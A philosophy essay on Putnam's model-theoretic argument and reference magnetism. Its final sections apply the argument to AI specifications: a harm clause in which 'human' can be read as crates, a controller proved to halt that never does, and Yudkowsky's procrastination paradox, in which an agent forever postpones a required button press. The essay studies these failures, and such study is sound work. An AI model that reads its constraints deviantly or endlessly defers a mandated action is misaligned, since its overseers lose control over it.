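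Lewis thinks many people find "just more theory" hard to answer because the rules of debate favour sceptics. The sceptic asks how any word can have a definite referent, and the realist answers by describing a constraint. The sceptic then asks what gives the words of that answer their referents. Repeating the answer begs the question, and a different answer invites the same challenge. The realist can't win the debate, but may still have described the right constraint, in words that have definite referents because of it. "Truth is one thing, winning disputations is another," Lewis writes. This is a good defence, but it shows only that Putnam's challenge doesn't refute a proposed constraint. Lewis thinks there is one because he finds Putnam's conclusion incredible.

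Lewis also finds a better motive for the "just more theory" reply, though he rejects it. Because language is a human convention, any true theory of reference may seem to be true because people have decided to use words that way. Every constraint would then rest on what people say or think, and so would be more theory. Lewis concludes instead that what people say and think doesn't determine what they refer to, or even what determines it. A writer therefore can't bring a constraint into force by adding a clause that states it.

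Lewis also asks why Putnam's argument was supposed to spare Platonists, who say that the mind grasps its objects directly. A critic who can reinterpret "causes" can also reinterpret "grasps", and Putnam never explained why a mysterious mental contact with a cat would fix reference any better than holding the cat.

### Causal connections

Michael Devitt defended a causal constraint against Putnam in 1983. In *On Determining Reference* (1997), he argues that a causal relation connects "cat" with cats. If someone asks what connects the word "cause" with causation, he answers that a causal relation does that too. He gives the same answer for every word in the explanation, and concludes that no word needs Putnam's "metaphysical glue". Devitt says that Putnam later described this position accurately but only repeated his original objection.

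Another of Putnam's objections used cats\* and mats\*, which in the actual world are cherries and trees. He argued that a cat's being on a mat and a cat\*'s being on a mat\* are the same event, so whatever one causes, the other causes too. Devitt finds this hard to accept. He answers that even if it were true, cats and cherries wouldn't have to have the same effects, and the causal theory is about cats, not about the event of a cat being on a mat.

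Putnam's other objection is more serious. Many things contribute to someone's saying "cat", including the light in the room and the parents who taught the word. He argued that which of them counts as *the* cause depends on human interests, not on the world itself. Devitt can grant this as long as something in nature distinguishes the connection between "cat" and cats from the one between "cat" and dogs. He finds this plausible but admits he has nothing interesting to say about causation to support it. He adds that if the objection worked, it would also count against every causally explained property in psychology, economics and history.

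A causal theory also has to specify which causal connection determines reference. Whenever Nana the cat causes someone to say "cat", so does a part of Nana, a stage of her life, a feline and a mammal. Philosophers call this the qua-problem, and Devitt doubts that theories based on causal history can solve it on their own. Causal theories also cover few words. In 1984 Lewis found a fairly well-developed one for names of people and places and a sketch of one for names of chemical substances and species, but no sign of one for the word "in".

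Lewis warned causal theorists not to exchange their theory for a similar-looking view he called causal descriptivism. On a causal theory, "beech" refers to beeches because they stand in a certain causal relation to uses of the word, whether or not anyone has described that relation. On causal descriptivism, it refers to beeches because people accept a description such as "Beeches are the causal source of my uses of 'beech'", and that description, unlike the causal relation itself, is just more theory.

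Lewis preferred causal descriptivism, because he thought descriptions fix reference correctly in some cases where causal theories get it wrong. He therefore needed a different constraint from outside the theory.

### Natural properties

Lewis took the constraint from Gary Merrill, who proposed it on behalf of realists in a 1980 paper. Merrill did not endorse it, as the University of Manchester's *Letter of the Month September 2018* (2018) explains, and Lewis was already discussing it with him by letter in October 1978. The constraint applies to the things words refer to, not to the people who use them. Lewis mentions an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, and most classes are even more miscellaneous than that. A few classes contain things that really resemble one another, and Merrill proposed that words can refer only to these.

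Lewis made this a matter of degree. The class of silver things is more eligible to be meant than the class of metal things, followed by the class of green things and then the class of grue things. (Nelson Goodman coined "grue" to mean roughly "green before a certain date and blue after it".) The most eligible properties are the fundamental ones that physics discovers, such as mass and charge. The longer another property's definition in terms of these would be, the less natural it is. Definitions of cats, pencils and puddles would be very long, and those of completely miscellaneous classes far longer.

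The intended interpretation is the one that best balances the eligibility of its referents against the truth of people's total theory. Eligibility alone can't settle what "grue" refers to, because green would be a more eligible referent, but the people who use the word defined it differently. In this case, fit outweighs eligibility. Lewis accepts that how to weigh the two is vague and that some indeterminacy will remain. For example, he thinks undetached rabbit parts are hardly less eligible than rabbits.

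Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, shows that the eligibility requirement, which can look like a rule invented to exclude bad cases, follows from views Lewis already held about scientific laws. Two theories of physics could differ only in that one has an extra law about atoms travelling faster than light, which never happens. Both would fit every fact. Lewis held that the true laws are those of the theory that best combines simplicity, strength and fit, so the extra law is not a law. Simplicity has to be measured in a fixed vocabulary, because otherwise someone could let "P" mean "such that this whole theory is true" and state all of physics as "Something is P". Lewis therefore measured it in terms of natural properties. If a theory of what words refer to is also correct only if it is the best one, its eligibility is just its simplicity, measured in the same way.

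### Two meanings for "human"

A small language for the warehouse has the words "human", "crate" and "heavier than", which have their usual meanings on the ordinary reading. On the swapped reading, each object has a partner (Ann and crate 1, Ben and crate 2, Cem and crate 3), and every word applies to the partners of the things it ordinarily applies to. Suppose that defining people in physical terms takes 40 symbols, defining crates takes 40, defining "heavier than" takes 5, and defining "partner" takes 30. These numbers are invented and far too small, but only the comparison matters.

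| Word | Ordinary reading | Cost | Swapped reading | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human | people | 40 | crates | 40 |
| crate | crates | 40 | people | 40 |
| heavier than | is heavier than | 5 | has a partner heavier than the other's partner | 35 |
| Total | | 85 | | 115 |

The same sentences are true on the ordinary and permuted readings, so both fit equally well, but the ordinary reading is better because its referents are more natural. Williams argues more generally that describing a permuted reading requires starting from the ordinary one and adding the permutation, so a meaning that took *n* symbols to describe now takes at least *n* + 1. He adds that this doesn't guarantee the ordinary reading is always better, since some permuted meanings might also have short descriptions that nobody has thought of.

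Without "heavier than", the two readings tie at 80. People and crates are both reasonably natural classes, so swapping them doesn't make a reading less eligible unless some other word has to take on an awkward meaning to compensate. This matters for the harm clause, which contains only "human" and "harmed". Ten choices for "human" make the clause true in the run where Ann is hurt. Nine of them mix people with crates, which makes them less eligible. The tenth is the three crates. Eligibility gives no reason to reject it, and fit favours it over the ordinary reading, on which the clause is false.

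So someone who applied Lewis's balance to the harm clause alone would conclude that "human" means "crate". The writer of the clause avoids this because "human" is an English word, and English speakers accept many other sentences with it, about what humans eat, say and weigh. Naturalness helps fix a word's meaning through everything else people say with it, and a short specification leaves out nearly all of that.

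Lewis may not have meant any of this as his own theory of language. *Lewis on magnetism* notes that nearly everywhere else he held that conventions of use determine what a language means. In *Putnam's Paradox* he says he would rather start with the content of people's thoughts and move from there to language, but he thinks the same problem would then arise for thought instead.

### Worlds where "human" refers to numbers

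Williams also describes a case where naturalness selects a deviant reading. Unlike a permutation, Henkin's method for building a model of a consistent theory doesn't start from the intended model, so a description of the result needn't be longer than a description of the original. Suppose everything people find too obvious to question is consistent with there being exactly *n* things. Then it has a model whose objects are the numbers below *n*, and one can list the numbers each word applies to. Let *m* be the number of uses of "and", "or" and similar words in the whole list.

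The number *m* depends only on what people believe and on *n*, not on physics. But the length of the definitions that the ordinary reading needs depends on how far people and crates are from the fundamental properties. Imagine a world just like ours from quarks upwards, except that its quarks consist of smaller things, which consist of still smaller things, and so on through many layers. Each layer makes the definition of a human longer. With enough layers, the ordinary reading needs definitions longer than *m*, and the numerical reading ranks above it. In such a world, "human" would not refer to humans, although people there talk and act exactly as we do.

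Lewis could avoid the problem by allowing that being human is natural in itself, however deep physics goes. But he would then have to give up an important part of his view, that perfectly natural properties exist only at the bottom level. A causal constraint rules out the numerical reading more easily, because numbers don't cause anyone to say "human". Lewis mentions in *Putnam's Paradox* the option of disqualifying some interpretations on causal grounds and choosing among the rest by other means, and the numerical reading is a good reason to take that option.

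### Too many relations between words and things

The hardest objection to Lewis is that other constraints select other readings just as firmly as his selects the ordinary one, so he needs to explain why conforming to his constraint should make something the meaning of a word. A critic can raise this objection while accepting his distinction between conforming to a constraint and stating it, and while granting that "natural" and "causes" mean what he thinks they mean.

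It is easy to construct a rival. Let *c*(A) be the cost of a meaning A on Lewis's scale, and let π(A) be the meaning that applies to the partners of the things A applies to. The rival scale is

$$c^{*}(A) = c(\pi(A))$$

On this scale the totals in the table are reversed, with 115 for the ordinary reading and 85 for the swapped one. The fit is still equal, so the lower total selects the swapped reading. Two relations therefore connect words with things. Reference, which Lewis defines with *c*, connects "human" with people, while a second relation, defined in the same way with *c*\*, connects it with crates. Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, calls the second kind of relation "shmeference" and the properties it favours "shmatural". Since any permutation produces a rival scale, there are enormously many relations of this kind, and Lewis needs to show that his is privileged.

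In 2018 Shamik Dasgupta developed a general form of this argument, which Sider sets out. Realists about natural properties think people ought to use them. On their view, scientists should look for laws stated in natural terms, everyone should expect the next emerald to be green and not grue, and reference matters more than shmeference. They also think this is objective and would hold whatever people cared about. Dasgupta agrees with the advice but asks what explains it. He is content with an explanation based on human habits, such as Goodman's view that we make predictions with "green" because we have long used the word that way. A realist can't accept such an explanation, because it would make the value of natural properties depend on us. But whenever a realist cites some relation to explain the advice, Dasgupta replies that such relations are easy to come by and produces a parallel one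 that favours shmatural properties.

A realist might say that reference simply is the relation Lewis describes and that talk of shmeference changes the subject. Sider attributes a reply along these lines to Jonathan Schaffer. Devitt had considered a similar answer in 1997 and called it naive. We do call the relation between "Nana" and Nana reference, but people who ask about shmeference want to know why its difference from reference matters.

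Devitt came to think that his own causal reply was incomplete, because a different causal relation connects "cat" with dogs. He answers that reference helps to explain what people do. Suppose a woman sees a cat, Nana, thinks "I love that cat" and strokes her. The fact that the thought is about Nana helps to explain both why the woman strokes her and why Nana's presence caused the thought. A reading on which the thought is about Fido, the dog next door, explains neither. Or suppose that someone correctly believes "If I do this, I will get *y*", wants *y* and acts. That person gets what "*y*" refers to, but on a deviant reading "*y*" stands for something the person may never get.

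This explains why people care about reference, but it doesn't quite remove the symmetry. If a permutation pairs Nana with Fido, a parallel rule says that people stroke the partner of whatever their thoughts shmefer to, and it predicts exactly the same behaviour. Devitt could reply that the parallel rule is a bad explanation, because Fido may be asleep next door and have nothing to do with the stroking. That seems right, but it assumes that explanations should follow real causes rather than go through arbitrary partners, which is the kind of preference Dasgupta wants realists to justify.

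Sider argues instead that Dasgupta's rivals don't threaten objectivity. In his view, a sentence fails to be objective only if its truth value changes under some other meaning that is equally natural and could do the same job in the language. Some bars call an "appletini", made with apple liqueur, a martini. Whether it is one is not objective, because people could easily have drawn the boundary elsewhere, and neither boundary is more natural. If Mars contained a single atom of lithium, someone could define "lithium-minus" to mean lithium other than that atom, and "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant lithium-minus. But it would still be objective that there is lithium on Mars, because lithium-minus is a much less natural property than lithium.

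Sider uses this test to defend the claim that scientists ought to aim for laws. He assumes that a correct account of this "ought" mentions natural properties, so the version that mentions shmatural ones is far less natural and poses no threat. The same reasoning protects reference from shmeference. Dasgupta could object that this uses naturalness to defend naturalness, and that shmeference is better by the standard of "shmobjectivity". Sider accepts that his defence might not persuade Dasgupta or even someone undecided. He thinks realists need only a position that is plausible by their own lights and lets them reasonably resist the argument.

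In a paper forthcoming in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, Andrews tries to answer Dasgupta by arguing that Dasgupta and other anti-realists face a similar challenge, and that this makes it legitimate to hold that some norms need no explanation. If he is right, realists owe no more of an explanation than anti-realists do, though they would still be accepting the choice of reference over shmeference without one.

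Sider's defensive position is reasonable for "cat". Nearly everyone, including Putnam, starts out certain that the word refers to cats, and an argument that relies on Dasgupta's questionable demand for an explanation shouldn't overturn that certainty. The position is much weaker for "all subsets", because many people who have thought hard about the phrase doubt that it has a single meaning.

### Mathematical words

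If numbers and sets cause nothing, as most philosophers who believe in them think, a causal constraint can't connect "seven" with the number seven. It may help indirectly, because causes can fix what "people" stands for in "There are three people in the warehouse", and that limits what "three" can mean. But people count only fairly small collections, and the numbers they use for this behave the same way in every model of arithmetic, including the models with late numbers.

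Naturalness doesn't depend on causes, so it might limit reference where causes can't. Saul Kripke, discussing Wittgenstein, described a function called "quaddition". Sud's *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* uses a version that agrees with addition for moderately sized numbers but gives 5 for extremely large ones. No sum that anyone has done or could do would show that "+" means addition rather than quaddition. Lewis's answer is that addition is more natural. A defender of full semantics can similarly argue that the full reading of "every set" is more natural than a Henkin reading that permits late numbers, because the Henkin reading has to leave sets out. This would answer Putnam without crediting anyone with a special mental power.

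Lewis describes eligibility as a property of the things and classes that names and predicates stand for, and "every" is neither a name nor a predicate. Sud reports a problem Williams raised about this. The Löwenheim-Skolem theorem gives a reading on which "real number" stands for some countable class of reals, and naturalness excludes that reading because the class is gerrymandered. But one can instead leave "real number" with its proper meaning and let "every" range over a countable domain. No predicate then has an unnatural meaning, so naturalness does not exclude this second reading.

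Sud proves a more general result. He assumes that no formula of our language can express some proposition *q*, much as a language without words for knowledge can't express that someone knows that grass is green. Then no predicate of the language has the meaning that yields *q* for every object, since applying such a predicate to an object would express *q*. We can now reinterpret "there is" so that it gives a bizarre result for that one meaning, such as the proposition that monkeys fly, and behaves normally for all others. No sentence combines "there is" with that meaning, so every sentence still expresses the same proposition, and every name and predicate keeps its referent.

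Naturalness can exclude the bizarre reading only if some meanings of "there is" are more natural than others. Theodore Sider accepts that some are, and Sud argues that anyone who uses naturalness against Putnam should too. Lewis noticed part of the difficulty, since he agreed with Robert Farrell that Putnam had no right to treat the meanings of logical words as fixed in advance. Naturalness could fix the meaning of "every set" only if one range of sets were the most natural. Hamkins, who believes in many equally real universes of sets, denies that any range is, and an appeal to naturalness gives him no independent reason to change his mind.

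Some indeterminacy in mathematics would be harmless. Williams mentions the complex numbers, where exchanging *i* and −*i* throughout preserves all the arithmetic. Neither assignment is more natural than the other, but the choice never affects the truth of any sentence of that arithmetic. Late numbers are different, because some arithmetical sentences are true in one model and false in another.

Lewis would need to extend his scale to mathematics to exclude late numbers. *Putnam's Paradox* measures naturalness by the length of a definition in terms of physical properties, and it is unclear how anyone could define the natural numbers that way. If the natural numbers have no place on the scale, it can't rank them above a series with late numbers. Adding the vocabulary of first-order arithmetic to the physical properties wouldn't be enough, because that vocabulary can't exclude late numbers.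 A short definition that does exclude them needs a notion such as "finite" or "every set", so the natural numbers would have a privileged place on the scale only if that notion already had one.

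## Whether the sceptical argument undermines itself

A sceptic here is someone who claims that our words might be about a deviant model, or that nothing settles whether they are. Putnam was not a sceptic in this sense, but people have used his arguments to support scepticism. Lewis thought that a realist could be right about reference and still lose every debate with a sceptic. Other philosophers think this concedes too much, because the sceptic needs meaningful words to state the doubt.

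### A countable model that isn't countable by its own lights

Thomas Tymoczko in 1989 and Adrian Moore in 2001 argued that nobody can coherently suggest that our words are about a countable model of set theory. They adapted Putnam's argument that we are not brains in vats. Suppose everyone in some world has always been a brain in a vat. Nobody there has ever dealt with a brain, so their word "brain" doesn't refer to brains. Our word does, so we are not in that world.

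Button, in *Brains in vats and model theory*, gives a detailed version for sets. He assumes that ZF has a transitive model, one that uses the real membership relation and contains every member of its members. A version of the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem then gives a countable transitive model, H. As in Skolem's paradox, H contains a set b that is countable but not countable-in-H, meaning that some function counts b but H contains no such function.

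The sceptic suggests that the real universe of sets might be like H. Every set would be countable, and we would never notice, because all our set theory would still be true. Button replies:

1. If our words were about H, our word "countable" would apply only to sets that are countable-in-H.
2. Our word "countable" applies to some sets that are not countable-in-H.
3. So our words are not about H.

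The sceptic has to accept the first premise, having proposed interpreting our words according to H. Button argues that the sceptic also needs the second premise, even though it seems to be the very claim in doubt. If "countable" meant countable-in-H, then "Every set is countable" would mean that every set is countable-in-H, which is false because b is not countable-in-H. The sceptic wanted to say that even b is countable, and can say so only if "countable" applies to b, so people living in the sceptic's scenario could not describe it.

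The same reasoning works for late numbers. Someone might say, "Perhaps our numbers include one that nobody could reach from 0 in finitely many steps." If our words were about a model with a late number u, "finitely many" would also cover u steps, so the sentence would be false. The sentence describes u correctly only if "finitely many" excludes u steps, but then u is not one of our numbers. Similarly, "Our word 'cat' doesn't refer to cats" expresses the intended worry only if its last word refers to cats.

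Button considers two replies the sceptic might make. The first is that "countable" has a narrower meaning in mathematics than in philosophy. But the sceptic's scenario uses only mathematical vocabulary and depends on a mathematical theorem, so it is hard to see what would give the word a different meaning there. The second is to concede the refutation, but suggest that everything said so far, including the refutation, might be about a countable universe. The sceptic can repeat this reply after each refutation, and may conclude that no set is *absolutely* uncountable. Button answers that the same refutation works every time. If we can understand the absolute viewpoint, we can repeat the refutation there, and if we can't, the sceptic hasn't given us anything to worry about.

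A more cautious sceptic says only that "countable" has two equally good meanings, the ordinary one and countable-in-H. The fact that "countable" applies to exactly the countable sets doesn't show that it is definite because, as Field pointed out, "bald" applies to exactly the bald people and is still vague. Button replies that the cases differ. "Fewer than n hairs" and "fewer than n + 1 hairs" can be equally good meanings for "bald" because nobody has settled whether a person with n hairs is bald. But the sceptic has just proved that b is countable, and so can't offer a meaning that leaves b out.

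This seems right about H, and about any other model that someone describes well enough to show where it goes wrong. It doesn't affect someone who says only that nothing settles the continuum hypothesis, because they haven't pointed to a set and then proposed a meaning that misdescribes it.

### Finite formulas and finite proofs

The other charge of self-refutation is that a sceptic who uses deviant models from first-order logic to show that the numbers have no unique structure seems to presuppose the standard numbers. Button and Walsh find this charge in work by Timothy Bays, Benacerraf and Field. First-order logic relies on the notion of finiteness. A formula can have any finite length but not an infinite one, a proof is a finite list of formulas, and the definition of truth works up from simple sentences to complex ones in finitely many steps. The compactness argument for the late halt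 also needed the notion, since it considered every *finite* subset of a theory.

Formulas and proofs are finite strings of symbols, and the notion of a finite string is closely connected to that of a natural number. Consider the strings |, ||, ||| and so on, each with one more stroke than the last. If it is definite which strings are finite, these strings have the structure of the natural numbers. So nobody can consistently hold that "formula" and "proof" are perfectly definite while "number" is not. That position would appeal to anyone who thinks arithmetic is only a matter of what follows from the axioms.

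A sceptic can extend the doubt to strings. Suppose that the numbers of the metatheory include a late number u. The late-halt argument used one sentence for each number, so it now includes a sentence stating that the machine has not halted at step u. Compactness still holds, because it is a theorem of ZFC, and it gives a model in which the machine halts after step u. Whatever "finite" means, then, compactness gives a halt that is late by that standard, and the sceptic can use the theorem without claiming that the word has a settled meaning.

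But this sceptic has to say that there may be no fact about whether a contradiction follows from ZFC, because "follows" means that a finite proof exists. Many people who doubt that the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value would not go nearly that far.

None of this affects relabelled models much. The general theorem about permutations covers sentences of every finite length, but the warehouse specification has only two short clauses, so anyone can check by hand that the crate reading makes the harm clause true. Even if the finiteness argument succeeds, it fixes only the structure of the numbers.

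### Borrowing the opponent's assumptions

Putnam's defenders reply that he may treat "finite" and "countable" as definite because his opponent believes they are. Similarly, a mathematician can prove that √2 is irrational by supposing that it is a fraction, without believing it. Button also describes Putnam's strategy as a proof by contradiction. Putnam starts from a philosophical picture, such as moderate realism, and shows that it leaves some sceptical doubt unanswerable. He then shows that the doubt refutes itself, and concludes that the picture is wrong. On this account, the self-refutation arguments are part of Putnam's case, so they can hardly count against it.

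Bays raised a technical difficulty about which assumptions Putnam can use. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory T with enough arithmetic can't prove that it has a model, so Putnam has to use a stronger theory to show that T has a deviant one. A realist who believes only T can reject the stronger theory, and one who believes the stronger theory can reply that a deviant model of T might not be a model of everything they believe.

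In *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, Button answers that Putnam needs only a conditional. T proves that if T is consistent then it has a countable model, since this takes very little mathematics. The realist supplies the missing premise by believing that T is true, and therefore consistent. Button argues that the realist gains nothing by adding "T is consistent" to T, because T proves the same conditional about the stronger theory. He accepts that Bays's objection causes real trouble for the argument about V = L, but not for the simpler arguments from countable and permuted models.

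Still, a reductio refutes only a combination of beliefs, and the opponent can choose which one to give up. The moderate realist whom Button describes believes that we can pick out mathematical objects only through formal theories. A realist about cats has no reason to believe the same about cats. Even for sets, Muller (2004) argues in *Deflating Skolem* that the sceptic begs the question by relying on a general assumption about what the concept of a set means.

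Showing that a doubt is unstable also doesn't explain how words get their meanings. Someone who says in fluent English "I can't speak English" is wrong, but we don't learn from this how they came to speak it. Parsons advised taking one's own language at face value, which is reasonable advice for a speaker but doesn't explain meaning either. In *Mathematical internal realism*, Button insists that we need an explanation, because nobody is born with the concept of number. A philosopher could call it a brute fact that our informal practice picks out one structure, or luck that everyone who learns the practice picks out the same one. Button finds these answers equally absurd.

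### Whether "just more theory" begs the question

Lewis, Devitt and many others object that the "just more theory" reply begs the question, because it seems to assume that causation doesn't fix reference. Igor Douven's *Putnam's Model-Theoretic Argument Reconstructed* (1999) offers a reading on which the reply is legitimate.

Douven's realist has three beliefs. Any empirical theory might be false, however good the evidence for it. A true theory is one that corresponds to the world. And theories of reference are themselves empirical theories. The argument then goes as follows, where "the causal theory" means the view that causes or other natural facts fix reference:

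1. The causal theory is empirical, so it might be false. Imagine a world in which it is.
2. In that world, nothing singles out one interpretation as correct. A theory there corresponds to the world, and so is true, as long as it is true under some interpretation.
3. The causal theory is consistent, so it is true under some interpretation, provided that the world contains infinitely many things.
4. The causal theory is therefore true in a world where it was supposed to be false.

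Putnam no longer has to claim that the causal theory is actually false. He supposes that it is false in an imagined world and drops the supposition once it leads to a contradiction. He concludes that the realist's three beliefs can't all be right.

Pérez Otero (2002), in *Reasoning about Non-Actual Possibilities*, agrees that this makes better sense of Putnam but rejects the argument. He doubts the first step, because an empirical claim might be impossible to falsify in any world. According to Kripke, "Water is H₂O" is a scientific discovery, but water could not have been anything else. Pérez Otero doesn't press this doubt, and his main objection is to the second step. He argues that a realist has no reason to think truth becomes so easy to achieve when nothing connects words with things, and that accepting this step would make the difference between being true and being true under some interpretation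 an accident of the actual world, which no realist believes. *Douven on Putnam's model-theoretic argument* (2003) also concludes that the realists' original objections still stand.

The objection to the second step seems decisive. If nothing connected people's words with things, it would be more natural to say that their theories were neither true nor false than that nearly all of them were true. Douven clears Putnam of assuming that the causal theory is false, but the second step brings back much of global descriptivism, which Lewis had already rejected.

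### Van Fraassen on speaking one's own language

Bas van Fraassen thinks the puzzle disappears without any theory of what fixes reference. His 1997 article, which shares the title *Putnam's Paradox* with Lewis's, begins with Putnam's instruction to pick a model and match its objects with the things in the world. Van Fraassen asks how anyone could do this. Similarly, there are many ways to assign coordinates to the points of a perfect sphere in geometry, but we can't pick one, because nothing distinguishes the point we would like to call the North Pole from any other. We can pick one for the Earth because we have other ways to identify places on it.

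Interpreting our own language leads to a dilemma. If we can't describe the things in the world, we can't specify any function that links our words to them. If we can describe them, we can also say which functions are wrong. A function that doesn't link "cat" to cats is wrong, however many sentences it makes true. Suppose a theory implies that infinitely many things are water and infinitely many are not. If there are only finitely many water molecules, and so only finitely many samples of water, the theory is false, even though it would be true if "water" stood for something else.

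Van Fraassen calls "'Cat' denotes cats" a pragmatic tautology. It could have been false, since English could have developed so that "cat" meant gnats. But people who count "cat" as a word of their own language can't coherently deny it. They also can't coherently worry that "green" doesn't apply to some green things.

An obvious objection is that we could construct a new language to describe how our present one relates to the world. Cheng and Read (2026), in *The Hole Argument and Putnam's Paradox*, reply that the same puzzle would arise for the new language. Describing how its words relate to the world would take a third language, and so on without end, but people can construct only a finite number of languages. Cheng and Read therefore find van Fraassen's solution successful.

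It works well for "cat" but less well for "every set". Anyone who uses the phrase must accept that "every set" covers every set, but, as in Field's example of "bald", a sentence of this form can be undeniable even if its words are indefinite. Van Fraassen warns against confusing the two kinds of security, and he leaves the question of how people learn to use words to empirical science.

### Handing the specification to a machine

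Van Fraassen says his solution doesn't help anthropologists who have only recordings of an unfamiliar language. They have to find out what its words mean, and they may fail. He gives the example of Piet, a Dutch speaker who is studying English and asks, in Dutch, whether "cat" is a word for cats. Piet needs evidence to answer this question. Translated into English, it becomes "Is 'cat' a word for cats?", which English speakers can answer without evidence. Piet might even learn enough English to see that the answer to the English question has to be yes, and still not know what "cat" means.

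Unlike the anthropologists, a program that searches for proofs from the warehouse specification has no language in which to describe the possible meanings. Adding the sentence "'Human' denotes humans" to the specification would not settle the meaning, because the sentence is also true on a crate reading that reinterprets "denotes" to match. The program could use the sentence as a premise and draw correct conclusions from it while being in Piet's position.

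The self-refutation arguments don't help here either. They show that I can't coherently suppose my own word "human" stands for crates. But an operator who says "The system's symbol 'Human' stands for crates" is using "crates" in its ordinary sense to talk about a symbol in the system's language, so the statement is coherent and could be true.

A system that has learned from English text is a less clear case, since it may partly share the language. In another of van Fraassen's examples, crystals on a distant planet suddenly turn into living creatures that seem to speak German. He says this would suggest a first hypothesis about what they meant, which we might not keep. A machine's fluent English is better evidence of what it means, because its words come from ours. But someone still has to investigate Piet's kind of question.

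So the sceptic can no longer describe a deviant model and suggest that the writer's own words might be about it. The writer can't coherently think that "at some later step" allows a halt at u. Anyone who relies on the specification being consistent already treats "finite proof" as definite. But the sceptic can still ask how "human" and "finite" came to mean what they do. People can use both words well without knowing the answer. It matters much more to someone who must get a machine to interpret "human" correctly, because it would help show what the machine needs besides the sentences.

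## What richer logics and extra clauses change in a machine's reasoning

A machine that receives only the warehouse specification can still search for proofs, and its operators may let it act on what it proves. The problems that nonstandard models cause for the operators depend on which sentences the machine can prove and on what it does when it finds no proof.

### What a proof still guarantees

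The rules of deduction preserve truth in every model. If the axioms are true in the intended model, so is everything the machine derives from them, whatever other models the axioms have. Suppose the axioms correctly describe the machine's own program, and the machine proves the halting clause from them. Then the program halts after finitely many steps in the intended model, even if the same axioms also have a late-halt model.

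Nonstandard models limit what can be proved from first-order axioms. By Gödel's completeness theorem, the standard first-order rules prove exactly the sentences that are true in all models of the axioms, so a sentence that is true in the intended model but false in a nonstandard one has no proof. For example, a program could go through every possible proof from first-order Peano arithmetic (PA) and halt if it finds a contradiction. If PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians accept, the program never halts. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove that it never halts, so PA has a nonstandard model in which the program halts after a nonstandard number of steps.

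A missing proof is harmless if the machine acts only on what it has proved. A warehouse system that runs a program only after proving it will halt won't run the contradiction search. But a system that runs any program unless it can prove the program will never halt starts the search and waits forever. The harm clause has the same weakness if the system may do anything it can't prove harmful, since some harmful actions will have no proof of harm.

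### A consistent theory that is wrong about halting

All this assumes that the axioms are true in the intended model. Software can search a specification for contradictions, but a theory can be free of contradictions and still be false. Let Con(PA) be the arithmetical sentence stating that no number codes a proof of a contradiction from PA, and consider the theory

$$\mathrm{PA} + \neg\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA})$$

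If PA is consistent, so is this theory, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of Con(PA) from PA, which Gödel showed is impossible. Yet the theory proves that the contradiction search halts, because its new axiom is that some number codes a contradiction, and a search through the numbers in order must reach that number.

A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* (2012) explains how arithmetic can express a claim about a program. (Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which studied the theory of safe AI.) A single number can code a list of numbers, so it can code a program's state at one step or its whole history. "The program halts" then becomes "Some number codes a history that starts correctly, follows the program's rules at each step and ends in a halting state". In a nonstandard model, that number can be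 nonstandard and code a history of nonstandard length, which no computer could run. As the comments on the dialogue show, the sentence is then no longer about programs in any useful sense.

Suppose the warehouse controller responds to a stop command by starting the contradiction search, and halts the machine when the search ends. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that this controller satisfies the halting clause. The machine never halts, even though every step of the proof follows the rules and no finite test could refute the conclusion.

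The same theory is reliable when it proves that a program never halts. If a program halts at step 97, even Q, the weak arithmetic with no induction axioms, can prove that it halts, with a proof that follows the 97 steps. A consistent theory that includes Q therefore can't prove that this program never halts. It can still wrongly prove that some other program halts, because no finite calculation establishes that the program runs forever.

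| Claim about a given program and input | If it is true, can Q prove it? | If a consistent theory that includes Q proves it, is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| It halts within 1,000 steps | Yes | Yes |
| It never halts | Not always | Yes |
| It eventually halts | Yes | Not always |

Engineers call a claim that something bad never happens a safety property, and a claim that something eventually happens, such as the program stopping, a liveness property. For a program whose steps a computer can simulate, consistent axioms are enough to make a proof of safety trustworthy, but a proof of liveness needs axioms that are true of the ordinary numbers. An engineer who has checked only that the axioms are consistent therefore has more reason to believe the machine's safety proofs than its liveness proofs.

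### Agents that leave the button to their successors

Nobody would add ¬Con(PA) to a specification on purpose, but a designer could make a similar mistake while trying to build a system that trusts its own future reasoning. Yudkowsky described such a case for MIRI in 2013 and called it the procrastination paradox.

Suppose an agent must press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. At each step it may wait if it can prove that it will press the button later. To prove this, it needs to rely on its later reasoning. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. So the designer gives the agent a different theory at each step, $T_0$, $T_1$, $T_2$ and so on, and each theory proves that whatever the next one proves about the button is true.

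Consider the agent at step t. It can reason in $T_t$ as follows:

1. At step t + 1, I will either press the button or wait.
2. If I wait then, it will be because $T_{t+1}$ proves that the button gets pressed after step t + 1.
3. Whatever $T_{t+1}$ proves about the button is true.
4. So the button gets pressed after step t in either case, and I may wait now.

The agent can reason this way at every step, so it never presses the button, but $T_0$ proves that the button gets pressed. For each ordinary number n after 0, $T_0$ also proves that the agent waits at step n, because a finite calculation shows that the agent finds its proof there. So if $T_0$ is consistent, all its models are nonstandard, and the button is pressed at a nonstandard step, later than every ordinary number. Consistent sequences of theories like this exist, so searching them for contradictions wouldn't reveal the problem.

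A deadline removes the problem, because an agent that has to press the button by step 1,000 can't justify waiting at that step, so it presses then if it hasn't already. The designer also needs only finitely many theories. The last can be PA, the one before it PA plus an axiom that PA's theorems about the button are true, and so on back to step 0. All of these theories are true of the ordinary numbers. An endless sequence can't consist entirely of true theories, because the argument above shows that $T_0$ would prove something false.

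### Second-order axioms inside a theorem prover

Writing the specification in second-order logic does not solve these problems for a theorem prover. Under full semantics, second-order Peano arithmetic has no model with a late halt, but the prover works by applying rules to sentences, and the standard second-order rules also hold in every Henkin model. Choosing full semantics therefore gives the machine no new proofs.

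Andrew Gacek asked on a mailing list for users of the Isabelle proof assistant whether any theorem provers were based on Henkin semantics. Larry Paulson, who created Isabelle, said this was not his area, but his impression was that Henkin semantics gives a completeness theorem for the standard formal system. If so, there is no separate Henkin system to build a prover on. Choosing between Henkin and full semantics changes what people take the prover's sentences to mean, but it doesn't change the program.

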